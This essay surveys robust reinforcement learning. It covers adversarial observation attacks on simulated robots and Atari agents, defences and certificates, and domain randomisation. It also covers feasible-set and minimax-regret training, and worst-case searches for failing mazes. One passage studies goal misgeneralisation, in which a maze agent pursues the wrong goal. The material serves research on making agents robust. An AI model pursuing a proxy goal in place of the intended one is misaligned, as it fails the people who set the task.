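The adversary in the example can make a state that calls for moving on look like one that calls for staying. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers tasks in which it cannot. Its consistency assumption is that every state the adversary may show has the same optimal actions as the true state. An agent with the ordinary optimal policy then acts optimally whatever state it is shown, so its return is the same under attack as without one, and no policy can do better. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore also the best worst-case policy from every state, and robustness does not require giving up return when there is no attack.

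The proof is short because it relies on a strong assumption, that no change of size ε alters the optimal action. The readings of a simulated robot vary continuously, and a chain of such small changes usually connects any two states. The optimal action must then stay the same along the whole chain, so the assumption can hold everywhere only if one action is optimal in every state.

Li and colleagues argue that the assumption is very nearly true. They prove that exceptions occur only within ε of states where two actions tie or where the value of an action jumps, and they estimate that in complex tasks the exceptions fill a share of the state space of order εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. That estimate is right for isolated points, but the border between two regions with different best actions is usually a surface, and the states within ε of a surface fill a share of order ε. For example,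 if a state consists of 17 readings that each run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01, and the best action changes when the first reading passes 0.5, then the exceptions make up 2% of all states, while εᵈ is 10⁻³⁴.

Exceptions near such a border may still do little harm. If the value of each action changes by at most Lε over a distance ε, the competing actions are almost equally good there, so each wrong action loses at most 2Lε of future return, and the total loss is at most 2Lε/(1 − γ). This reasoning fails beside a ledge, where a small change of position can turn a safe step into a fall.

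The assumption fits Atari games better. Two different screens normally differ in some pixel by much more than 2/255, so a slightly altered screen still resembles only one real screen, and a perfect player could tell which one. If so, the agent lost at Pong because of a defect in its network, and better training could in principle remove that defect without lowering nominal performance.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group's earlier assumption about the task with a limit on the adversary, which may show the agent only states that have the same optimal actions as the true state. The theorem then holds in any such problem, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker that can exceed this limit.

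### How much return a changed action can cost

A designer who can't find the best policy can still try to limit the damage from an attack. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack, which is the most probability that a false observation can shift from some actions to others. At each step, the attack changes the agent's action with probability at most D.

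Suppose that no reward is larger than R or smaller than −R. At worst, a single changed action turns a run that would have earned R at every later step into one that earns −R, a loss of 2R/(1 − γ). The agent runs this risk at every step, and the discounted sum of the risks is at most D/(1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{attacked}}) \le \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D$$

where J is the expected return. Zhang and colleagues published a bound of this form with a slightly smaller constant. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the earlier derivation had left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. They also prove that D can be an average over the states that the agent visits, which is closer to what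 training programs compute than the maximum over all states.

A constant of 20,000 makes the bound very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. The bound allows a loss of 20 when D is only 0.001, and a loss of all 100 when D is 0.005.

The bound overstates the loss more when the agent can recover from a mistake. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step unless an attack changes its action, which happens with probability 0.001 at each step. If a wrong action ends all further reward, as a fall did for the walking robot, the return drops from 100 to 90.9. If a wrong action loses only that step's reward, the return drops to 99.9. The bound allows a loss of 20 in both cases because it does not depend on what the agent can do after a mistake.

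### Training against false observations

Training an agent on attacked runs may seem the obvious remedy, but early versions of it worked badly. Zhang and colleagues attacked the one-legged robot Hopper on half of its training steps. It then returned 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. They proposed adding a penalty to the ordinary training objective instead, a technique called regularisation. Their state-adversarial (SA) regularisation works as follows:

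1. The program collects runs with accurate observations, as in ordinary training.
2. For each visited state, it looks for the allowed false observation that would change the action probabilities most.
3. It multiplies the size of that change by a weight λ and adds the result to the training loss.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the combined loss.

The search in step 2 can follow gradients, but it may miss the most harmful observation. The alternative, convex relaxation, passes the whole range of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer, replacing each curved function with straight lines above and below it. The resulting output range is wider than the true one but certain to contain it. If training makes this range small, the true range must be small too.

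The penalty applies to harmless changes of action as well as harmful ones. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, distinguishes between the two. For each action, it calculates the highest and lowest probability that an attack could produce. It then constructs a hypothetical policy that gives every better-than-average action its lowest probability and every worse-than-average action its highest. It adds this policy's ordinary training loss to that of the real policy.

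WocaR-RL (Liang et al., 2022) also accounts for the later effects of an attack. It learns a second set of action values for the case where an attacker causes the worst action it can at every future step, and trains the policy to prefer actions for which these values are high. A robot trained this way could learn to keep away from a ledge, where one false observation would be disastrous, instead of only learning to ignore false observations once it is there.

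Li and colleagues (2024) instead change how training measures the network's errors. They start with the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary training reduces the average error of these estimates. Li and colleagues construct a task in which the average error can be arbitrarily small and the agent can choose correctly in nearly every state, yet almost every state has a close neighbour where the agent would choose wrongly. If the largest error is small, only a narrow band of states remains vulnerable. The distinction between average and worst case therefore matters in training as well as in testing.

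CAR-DQN searches around each sampled state for the perturbed observation that produces the largest error, and gives the most weight to the samples with the largest errors. On the Atari game RoadRunner, a network trained on average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under attack. The version trained on the largest errors scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 under attack.

All the penalty methods need a value for the weight λ. If it is too small, the agent stays vulnerable, and if it is too large, the agent learns little besides robustness. Andam and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a constraint, so that the designer sets the largest share of the nominal return that an attack may remove. The program estimates the loss from a bound like the one above, raises λ while the estimate exceeds the tolerance, and lowers it otherwise. They call the approach Robustness as a Constraint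 (RaC). Two versions, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, use the bounds that correspond to SA regularisation and RADIAL. A third, RaC-Mono, instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

The constraint is not a guarantee. To keep training stable, the program omits some terms of the bounds, and it uses the largest reward in recent runs instead of the largest possible reward. With a tolerance of 20%, the RaC-Radial agent for Hopper still lost 43% of its return under the strongest attack. The tolerance applies to discounted return and the test measured undiscounted reward, but the gap between 20% and 43% is large.

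*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still uses attacked training. Its agent acts on attacked observations during training, but the targets for its value estimates are computed from the true states, which are available because training normally takes place in a simulator.

### The 2026 tests

Andam and colleagues compared eight methods on three simulated robots: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and a running robot called HalfCheetah. They trained 2,328 attackers against the agent from each method on each robot, using three types of attack and many settings, and tested every attacker over 1,000 runs. The attacks alone took about 33,000 hours of processor time. In the table, the first number is the nominal return and the second is the lowest return under any of the three types of attack.

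| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularisation | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
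| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Nominal return is a poor predictor of return under attack. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL had the highest nominal return and the lowest return under attack. Adding SA regularisation lowered its nominal return by about 1,600 points and raised its return under attack by more than 4,200. Andam and colleagues explain this using their bounds on the loss for RADIAL and WocaR-RL. Each bound contains the method's own term and the term that SA regularisation reduces, so either method alone controls only part of its bound.

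A RaC method had the highest return under attack on every robot, but the best RaC method differed between robots. The best tolerance also varied. On Walker2d, RaC-SA returned 4,858 against one type of attack with a tolerance of 10%, but only 1,679 with a tolerance of 50%. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial did much worse at 10% than at 20%, so a lower tolerance doesn't always produce a more robust agent. Hopper remains difficult, because even the best return under attack was only 57% of the same agent's nominal return.

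The reported returns under attack probably overstate the methods' robustness. Andam and colleagues trained several agents for each method, discarded those that did badly in a preliminary attack and reported the best of the rest under attack. They also summarised the runs with an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters, so an agent that collapses in one attacked run out of five could still score highly. The returns under attack also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2,000 for RaC-Radial on Walker2d under one of the three attack types.

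As with RH-UCRL, a stronger search might find a more damaging attack. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported that their best agent for Walker2d returned 2,468 under the strongest of five attacks. The SA agent that Andam and colleagues trained for the same robot returned 401. Because these were different agents, stronger attacks may explain only part of the difference.

### What a certificate proves

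A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none can succeed. Convex relaxation can certify a single action by showing that its lowest possible score is above the highest possible scores of all the others, so no allowed change to the observation can alter the choice. Zhang and colleagues proved this for one of their Pong agents on every frame of 50 test games. No attacker within the limit could have changed the agent's actions in those games, so it was certain to win them 21–0.

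For Freeway, too, they certified every action, but that agent scored 30, compared with 34 for an ordinary one. For RoadRunner they could certify only 47.5% of actions, which CAR-DQN later raised to about 95%. Even a high percentage does not guarantee the agent's return, because one changed action can lead to states that the test games never reached, where nobody has certified the actions. Zhang and colleagues think their method cannot certify a return for most tasks.

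Randomised smoothing can provide such a guarantee for a limited attack. The agent deliberately adds random noise to every observation before acting, so a small attack makes little difference to what its network receives. In policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2022, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the noisy agent reaches a chosen return with probability q when nobody attacks it. If the total size of the attack over the whole run is at most b, it still reaches that return with probability at least

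$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - b/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack succeeds at least 74% of the time when b equals σ, and at least 36% of the time when b is twice σ. The proof covers attackers that adapt during the run, and it needs no knowledge of how the environment works.

The total b is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in every observation. This is a much tighter limit than the one in the SA-MDP, where the attacker can use its full allowance again at each step. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 screen by 1/255 has size 84/255, or about 0.33, so a total of 1 allows this change in only nine frames. Adding more noise can cover more frames, but it also makes it harder for the agent to see what is happening.

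CROP, a set of methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2022, also uses smoothing. It calculates how far an observation can move before the smoothed agent's action changes. It also computes a lower bound on the return of a run. One version does this by following every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause and taking the lowest return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing from the mean return to a risk-sensitive score, again with a limit on the total attack.

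### What robustness costs

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the ordinary and worst-case optima coincide in most practical tasks, so training for the worst case should not have to lower nominal return. Li, Lv and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, found in 2025 experiments that it often does. They trained robots both in the ordinary way and by maximin, against the strongest adversary they could construct.

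| Robot | Ordinary training, nominal | Ordinary training, attacked | Maximin training, nominal | Maximin training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Maximin training improved the attacked return of every robot but lowered the nominal return by 32% to 72%. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient training, which improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. Against the strongest adversary, many mediocre policies become stopping points, and the robot settles on one of them before it reaches the policy that is best by both criteria. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training, and they report that it consistently does better than plain maximin training. *Reward-Preserving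 Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also limits the attacks used in training.

Their explanation assumes that such a policy exists. The theorem behind it applies only if the adversary never changes the optimal action, which is doubtful for robots with continuous sensor readings. Some of the lost return may therefore reflect a conflict between the two criteria that better training could not remove.

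In other experiments, robust training left nominal return unchanged or even raised it. In 2020, SA regularisation raised the nominal return of a simulated humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times and found the improvement consistent. The humanoid has 376 sensor readings and is hard to train, and they suggest that a robust objective can help with such tasks even without an attack. CAR-DQN also improved nominal return on RoadRunner. This fits the view that the nominal and worst-case optima nearly coincide in Atari games with very small perturbations, and that the ordinary agent had not reached the optimum.

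A robust agent's lower nominal return is worth accepting only if attacks are frequent enough. If each run of Walker2d is either free of attacks or under the strongest one, the maximin agent in the table has the higher average return only when more than 73% of runs are attacked. The loss in nominal return was much smaller in the 2026 tests. RaC-Radial has a higher average return than WocaR-RL, the agent with the best nominal return, once about 15% of runs are attacked.

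These comparisons cover only unperturbed and adversarially perturbed observations. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz tested Atari agents on screen changes that did not depend on the agent, such as changes in brightness and contrast. Ordinary agents withstood these changes better than agents with robust training. A change in brightness can move every pixel by far more than 1/255, so it lies outside the set that the robust agents had trained for, and their certificates do not cover it. Li, Lv and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that enough robustness may improve generalisation. They base this on an analysis of how the two kinds of training behave, whereas Korkmaz measured performance on altered screens, so Korkmaz's result is more direct evidence about ordinary changes in what an agent sees.

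Attacks can also be weaker than the worst one allowed, and an agent prepared only for the worst then earns less return than it could. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024), Liu and colleagues measure an agent's cumulative regret against the policy that would have been best for the attacks it actually met. They show that an agent choosing from an unrestricted continuous range of policies cannot, in general, make its regret per run shrink towards zero. They therefore train a small set of policies in advance, leaving out any that another policy or a mixture of others could replace. After deployment, the agent tries these policies and increasingly uses the ones that earn the highest return.

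In their experiments with simulated robots, this agent did better than earlier robust agents both with and without attacks. But it must learn from its returns over many runs, so it suits situations where the same attacker returns repeatedly and the robot survives its early failures. On the first run it has no evidence about the attacker, and the worst-case return still depends on which policy it happens to try.

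## Training across randomised worlds, some of them impossible

The attacks in the previous section changed sensor readings by small amounts that the designers had fixed in advance. A robot trained in a simulator faces a wider set of differences when it works in a real building, because the simulator's friction, weights, delays and camera images may all be slightly wrong. Engineers usually respond by training the robot on many versions of the simulator, including some in which no policy may be able to do the task.

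### A robot hand

Domain randomisation draws a new version of the simulator for each run and trains the policy to maximise its average return over the draws. It applies the average-case criterion directly, over a distribution defined by the ranges the designers choose for the simulator's parameters. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used it to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018).

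The policy learned only in simulation. For each run, the program multiplied the block's measured size by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, the measured masses by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and the measured friction by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. It also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes to stand in for effects that the simulator left out. The researchers then counted how many rotations in a row the real hand completed before it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or reached 50.

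| Left out of training | Median rotations | All ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| Variation in physics | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Delays, pushes and similar effects | 2 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| All randomisation | 0 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The hand could do the task only when its policy was trained across varied simulations. With this variation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took 3 years in a single fixed simulator.

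Memory was important too. A policy that can store what happened earlier in a run can adjust to the world it is in, so it does not need one way of moving that suits every world. After five seconds of handling a block, the internal state of the policy network with memory was enough to predict in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Policies without memory reached a median of only 3 or 3.5 rotations on the real hand.

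Domain randomisation is still widely used. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists training on widely varied physics among the most common ways to prepare policies for the move from simulation to the real world. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), which teaches robot hands from human demonstrations, randomises friction and sensor noise, and applies random forces, across 16,384 simulated environments running in parallel on one graphics processor.

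### What a good average promises

The average return is measured over worlds drawn from the designers' distribution. The real hand operates in a single world, which may lie outside that distribution's ranges. The hand completed a mean of 43.4 rotations (median 50) in simulation and 18.8 (median 13) in reality.

A second policy, trained with one wrist joint locked, averaged 44.2 rotations in simulation, almost the same as the ordinary policy. On the real hand, its median was 28.5 rotations and its worst trial reached 9, compared with 1 for the ordinary policy. Ten trials per policy are few, and the team ran them at different times, but the simulated averages did not reveal such a difference. The ordinary policy most often dropped the block while tilting the wrist down.

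A policy can do well on average across the simulated worlds and still fail in the real one, even if the real world is among them. Suppose there are 50 equally likely simulators and the best policy for each would complete 50 rotations. A policy that averages 49 may complete 50 in all but one simulator and none in the other. In general, if the average shortfall over N equally likely worlds is ε, the shortfall in any one of them can be as large as Nε.

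Published guarantees are looser still. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the known bound on the loss in moving from uniformly randomised simulators to reality grows in proportion to N³ log N, where N is the number of simulators, so doubling N makes the bound more than eight times as large. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all the bounds its authors know of assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a task in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment, yet the policy with the highest average reward breaks a safety limit in the real one.

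The designers must also choose the ranges. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used a program to set them. Each parameter starts at a single measured value. The program repeatedly fixes one parameter at an end of its current range, draws the others at random and runs the policy. It widens the range at that end if the average number of successes is above an upper threshold, and narrows it if the average is below a lower threshold. Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

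This procedure tends to keep impossible worlds out of training, because a range stops growing once the policy does badly at its edge. But each test averages over all the other parameters, so the policy can fail every time on a rare combination, such as a slippery cube with a weak motor and a long delay, and the ranges can still widen.

### Leaving out what nobody could win

Maximin would force training to handle such combinations, but it stops being useful if the set contains a world that no agent can win, as happened when both of the van's roads were closed.

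Training on impossible conditions can also lead an agent to give up. Lanier and colleagues show this in Lava World, a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses 1 for each step until it finds a hidden goal, and a run lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the run with a penalty of 15, even if the goal is there. A maximin adversary learns to put the goal in the lava. The agent would then lose 20 by searching until time runs out, so it learns to jump into the lava at once. Domain randomisation produces the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions are in the lava.

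Their remedy, feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), keeps only the conditions in which some policy could return at least a chosen amount λ:

$$F_\lambda = \{\, c \in U : \max_{\pi} R(\pi, c) \ge \lambda \,\}$$

In the van example, a threshold of 50 removes the closure but keeps ice, where route B returns 60, and maximin picks B again. A threshold of 70 also removes ice, and maximin then picks A, whose worst remaining return is 90. The designers must therefore know what return they can reasonably expect in the worst condition that matters.

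Nobody knows the feasible set in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training. It repeats four steps:

1. It trains a new policy against the current mixture of conditions.
2. It draws a few new conditions at random and trains a separate policy on each one, to estimate the best return possible there.
3. It records the return of every policy so far in every condition so far. Where the estimated best return is below λ, it enters a large penalty for the adversary instead.
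4. It solves the resulting table as a game, finding a mixture of policies and a mixture of conditions such that neither side could gain by changing its own mixture. This is a Nash equilibrium.

The result is a mixture of policies, from which the agent draws one at the start of each run.

In Lava World, with λ at −10, FARR had the best worst-case return over the goals that an agent could reach. Lanier and colleagues also tested it on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using three thresholds for each. An adversary chose the distribution of random pushes and could make progress almost impossible. Plain maximin training consistently failed. Domain randomisation and training on regret (explained in the next part) did well at some thresholds and badly at others, while FARR did well at all of them. The comparison favours FARR somewhat, because Lanier and colleagues scored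 every method by its worst return over the feasible set, which only FARR is designed to maximise.

The method takes a lot of computation, since each new condition needs its own trained policy. If that policy learns poorly, the algorithm will classify a hard but winnable condition as impossible, and the agent will not prepare for it. The algorithm also searches for conditions at random, which works better for the pushes, described by two numbers, than it would for a whole building. *DexMimicAnything* has a cruder filter, which can exclude up to 5% of the starting points from training if they have led to failure more than 90% of the time over at least 20 visits.

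### Regret in place of return

Environment regret, the shortfall from the best return possible in a condition, needs no threshold to handle impossible conditions:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', c) - R(\pi, c)$$

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over all conditions is smallest.

| Condition | Return on A | Return on B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
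| Dry | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Rain | 90 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Ice | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Both roads closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With or without the closure, route A's largest regret is 60 and route B's is 30, so minimax regret picks B.

In this example, minimax regret picks the same route as maximin did before the closure, but the two criteria can disagree even when every condition is winnable. If there were no closure and route B returned only 10 on ice, maximin would still pick B, because route A returns 0 on ice. Route A's largest regret would be 10, on ice, and route B's would still be 30, on dry roads, so minimax regret would pick A. Maximin would give up 30 points on dry roads to gain 10 on ice. Minimax regret gives most weight to conditions in which the choice of route makes a large difference.

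Regret depends on which other options exist, so adding an option can change the choice between the original ones. If a third route returns 50 on ice and 0 in all other weather, the regret on ice rises to 50 for A and 40 for B. The largest regrets are now 50 for A, 40 for B and 100 for the new route, so minimax regret switches from A to B, even though the driver would never take the new route. Under maximin, adding an option changes the choice only if the new option has the highest worst-case return.

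Regret also cannot show whether a policy does harm. A regret of 60 may mean a return of 40 where 100 was possible, or −60 where 0 was possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore compare an agent's performance with the value of not deploying it and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The second value is normally far lower because such a course of events lacks everything people have built up. They grade a catastrophe by how far the agent's performance falls from the first value towards the second. In their grid example, the values are about 7.8 and 0, so a return of 3.9 is halfway to a complete catastrophe.

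### Levels made by an adversary

Regret is easy to calculate with two routes and four conditions, but a maze with walls in any of 169 squares has far too many layouts to list. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed letting a learning program choose the layouts. In unsupervised environment design, developers leave some features of an environment open, and the program decides how to set them for each round of training. Researchers call each setting a level.

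Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together: the protagonist, which is the agent that the developers want, a second agent called the antagonist, and an adversary that builds the levels. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

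An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward, because both agents fail. Among the mazes that only the antagonist can solve, the easiest give the adversary the most reward. An agent that reaches the goal after M of T allowed steps receives 1 − 0.9M/T. If T is 250 and the protagonist fails, a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps gives a regret of 0.91, and one that takes 125 steps gives 0.55. The adversary therefore starts with short mazes and moves to longer ones as the protagonist improves.

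Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes they had not seen before. PAIRED agents did clearly better than the others but still failed most trials. In Labyrinth, they reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with maximin and none for those trained with domain randomisation. In Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. In training, randomly placed blocks seldom form corridors, and a maximin adversary tends to wall off the goal.

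The theoretical guarantee is much stronger than the 18% result. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary could not jointly produce higher regret. They also prove that such a policy succeeds in every world where success is possible, provided that a single policy can succeed in all of them and that the gap in reward between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures.

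Neither of the other criteria has this property. Suppose one policy returns 75 in each of five levels, and five others each return 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which differs for each policy. If a return of 75 or more counts as success, only the steady policy always succeeds. But it averages 75, while the others average 80 when the levels are equally likely. Whatever the probabilities, at least one of the five averages 80 or more. Under minimax regret, the steady policy is best because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

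Dennis and colleagues illustrate maximin with two levels, the second of which is impossible to win. One policy returns 0 in both levels, and another returns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the policy that always returns 0 because its worst return is one point higher, even though it scores 100 points less in the first level.

### When the estimate is wrong

Training may not reach equilibrium. If the antagonist and the adversary do not coordinate, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level at equilibrium, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. A hard maze that neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve has an estimated regret of zero, just like an impossible one, so the adversary gets no reward for building it.

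Impossible worlds can stop learning from the start. In one version of PAIRED, the adversary could fill every square of the maze. Its choices were random at first, so most of its mazes were impossible and neither agent learned. The mazes that the protagonist solved had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the adversary could place at most 50 blocks.

Regret estimates can also be too high. Suppose success on a level is random and every policy succeeds half the time, so the true regret is zero. If each agent makes four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, while the protagonist's expected average is one half, so the expected estimate is about 0.44. The adversary can then keep choosing a level from which the protagonist learns nothing.

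*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret is infeasible to calculate in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. The paper instead selects levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered, although a level whose outcome depends on luck would also qualify. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the objective and tries to estimate it more accurately. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) extends regret-based selection to games with several players, where the program must choose the other players as well as the level.

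Minimax regret has a problem even when regret is estimated perfectly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the adversary presents only the levels with the highest regret, and that on some of these no policy may be able to reduce it further. Suppose an agent cannot see which of two mazes it is in, and no policy can get its regret below 30 in both. A policy with a regret of 30 in these mazes and 29 everywhere else already satisfies minimax regret. The adversary keeps presenting the two mazes, so the agent gets no practice elsewhere, although it might be able to reduce the 29 to zero. Beukman and colleagues observed this stagnation in experiments. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, continues to improve the policy on the remaining levels while keeping the minimax guarantee.

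### A capable agent with the wrong goal

In the examples so far, agents do badly in a new world because they lack the skill to do better. An agent can also keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, and if the cheese is then somewhere else, it will run skilfully to the corner and ignore the cheese.

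*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares how average-case training and minimax regret deal with this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which going to the corner is wrong. Always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most α. In practice, training only gets within some small ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore produce a policy that always goes to the corner. With α and ε both at 1%, a mouse following that policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but may lose nearly all the available return in a world where the cheese is always elsewhere.

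Minimax regret does not depend on how rare these levels are. The mouse can see the whole maze, so one policy could in principle have zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average return stays within ε of the best possible however the mix of levels changes after training. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can build, and it assumes the reward is correct in the rare ones.

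Their experiments used three tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so a mouse could learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time in the test mazes collecting more than it needed.

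The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, PLR⊥ and ACCEL. PLR⊥ saves the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL does the same and also makes slightly altered copies of saved levels. The researchers took the best possible return in a level to be either the highest the agent had achieved there or an exact figure from a program that solved the maze.

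Domain randomisation produced mice with the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, both regret-based methods worked at 1% with either regret estimate. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three tasks at every positive α tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When α was zero, it could still prevent the failure if its changes could move the cheese away from the corner.

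With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the key task. An agent seldom gets a high return by chance in a maze with few chests, so the highest recorded return is well below the best possible one and the regret estimate is too low. The adversary then avoids the mazes that would correct the agent's goal. Exact regret was available only because a program could solve these small mazes, so the results with estimated regret are a better guide to larger tasks.

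Maximin does not offer the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can permit goal misgeneralisation if the best possible return is low in some levels. The worst case is then poor whatever the agent does, and pursuing a wrong goal in other levels need not make it any worse.

How early in training the adversary finds the corrective levels may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents were trained on one target and then another. Brown and Young then tested them in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs. The agents' choices were consistent enough that, in about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Features of the first target continued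 to attract agents after training on the second, even when the second target did not share them. Brown and Young did not use regret to select levels, but their result suggests that a mouse that has learned to seek the corner might keep some of that preference even after the adversary starts moving the cheese.

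## Mazes, driving and walking: finding failures that averages miss

PAIRED and related methods search for difficult levels while an agent is learning. A similar search can test a trained agent whose policy is fixed. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues applied one to agents that navigate procedurally generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. Agents of this kind had recently matched human performance on average, but the search found mazes in which the tested agents failed to reach the goal, including some that were surprisingly simple.

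*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as derivative-free optimisation. The search runs the agent in some mazes, measures the average return in each, and uses the results to choose which mazes to try next, because it has no formula for how moving a wall changes the return. If each maze is a condition c, the search approximates the minimum of R(π, c) over c for a fixed policy π.

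In the worst mazes, the agent's probability of failure was close to 1, so it would fail on nearly every run. Randomly generated mazes almost never had such a high failure probability, so the average score did not reveal the problem. The failure probability stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls. A generator that usually builds complicated mazes may seldom produce such simple ones, but they could be common where the agent is used.

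Mazes that caused one agent to fail also tended to cause others to fail, even agents with significantly different network architectures. The cause may therefore be something the agents share, such as their training mazes. This overlap in failures also means that a second agent trained the same way may be a poor backup for the first.

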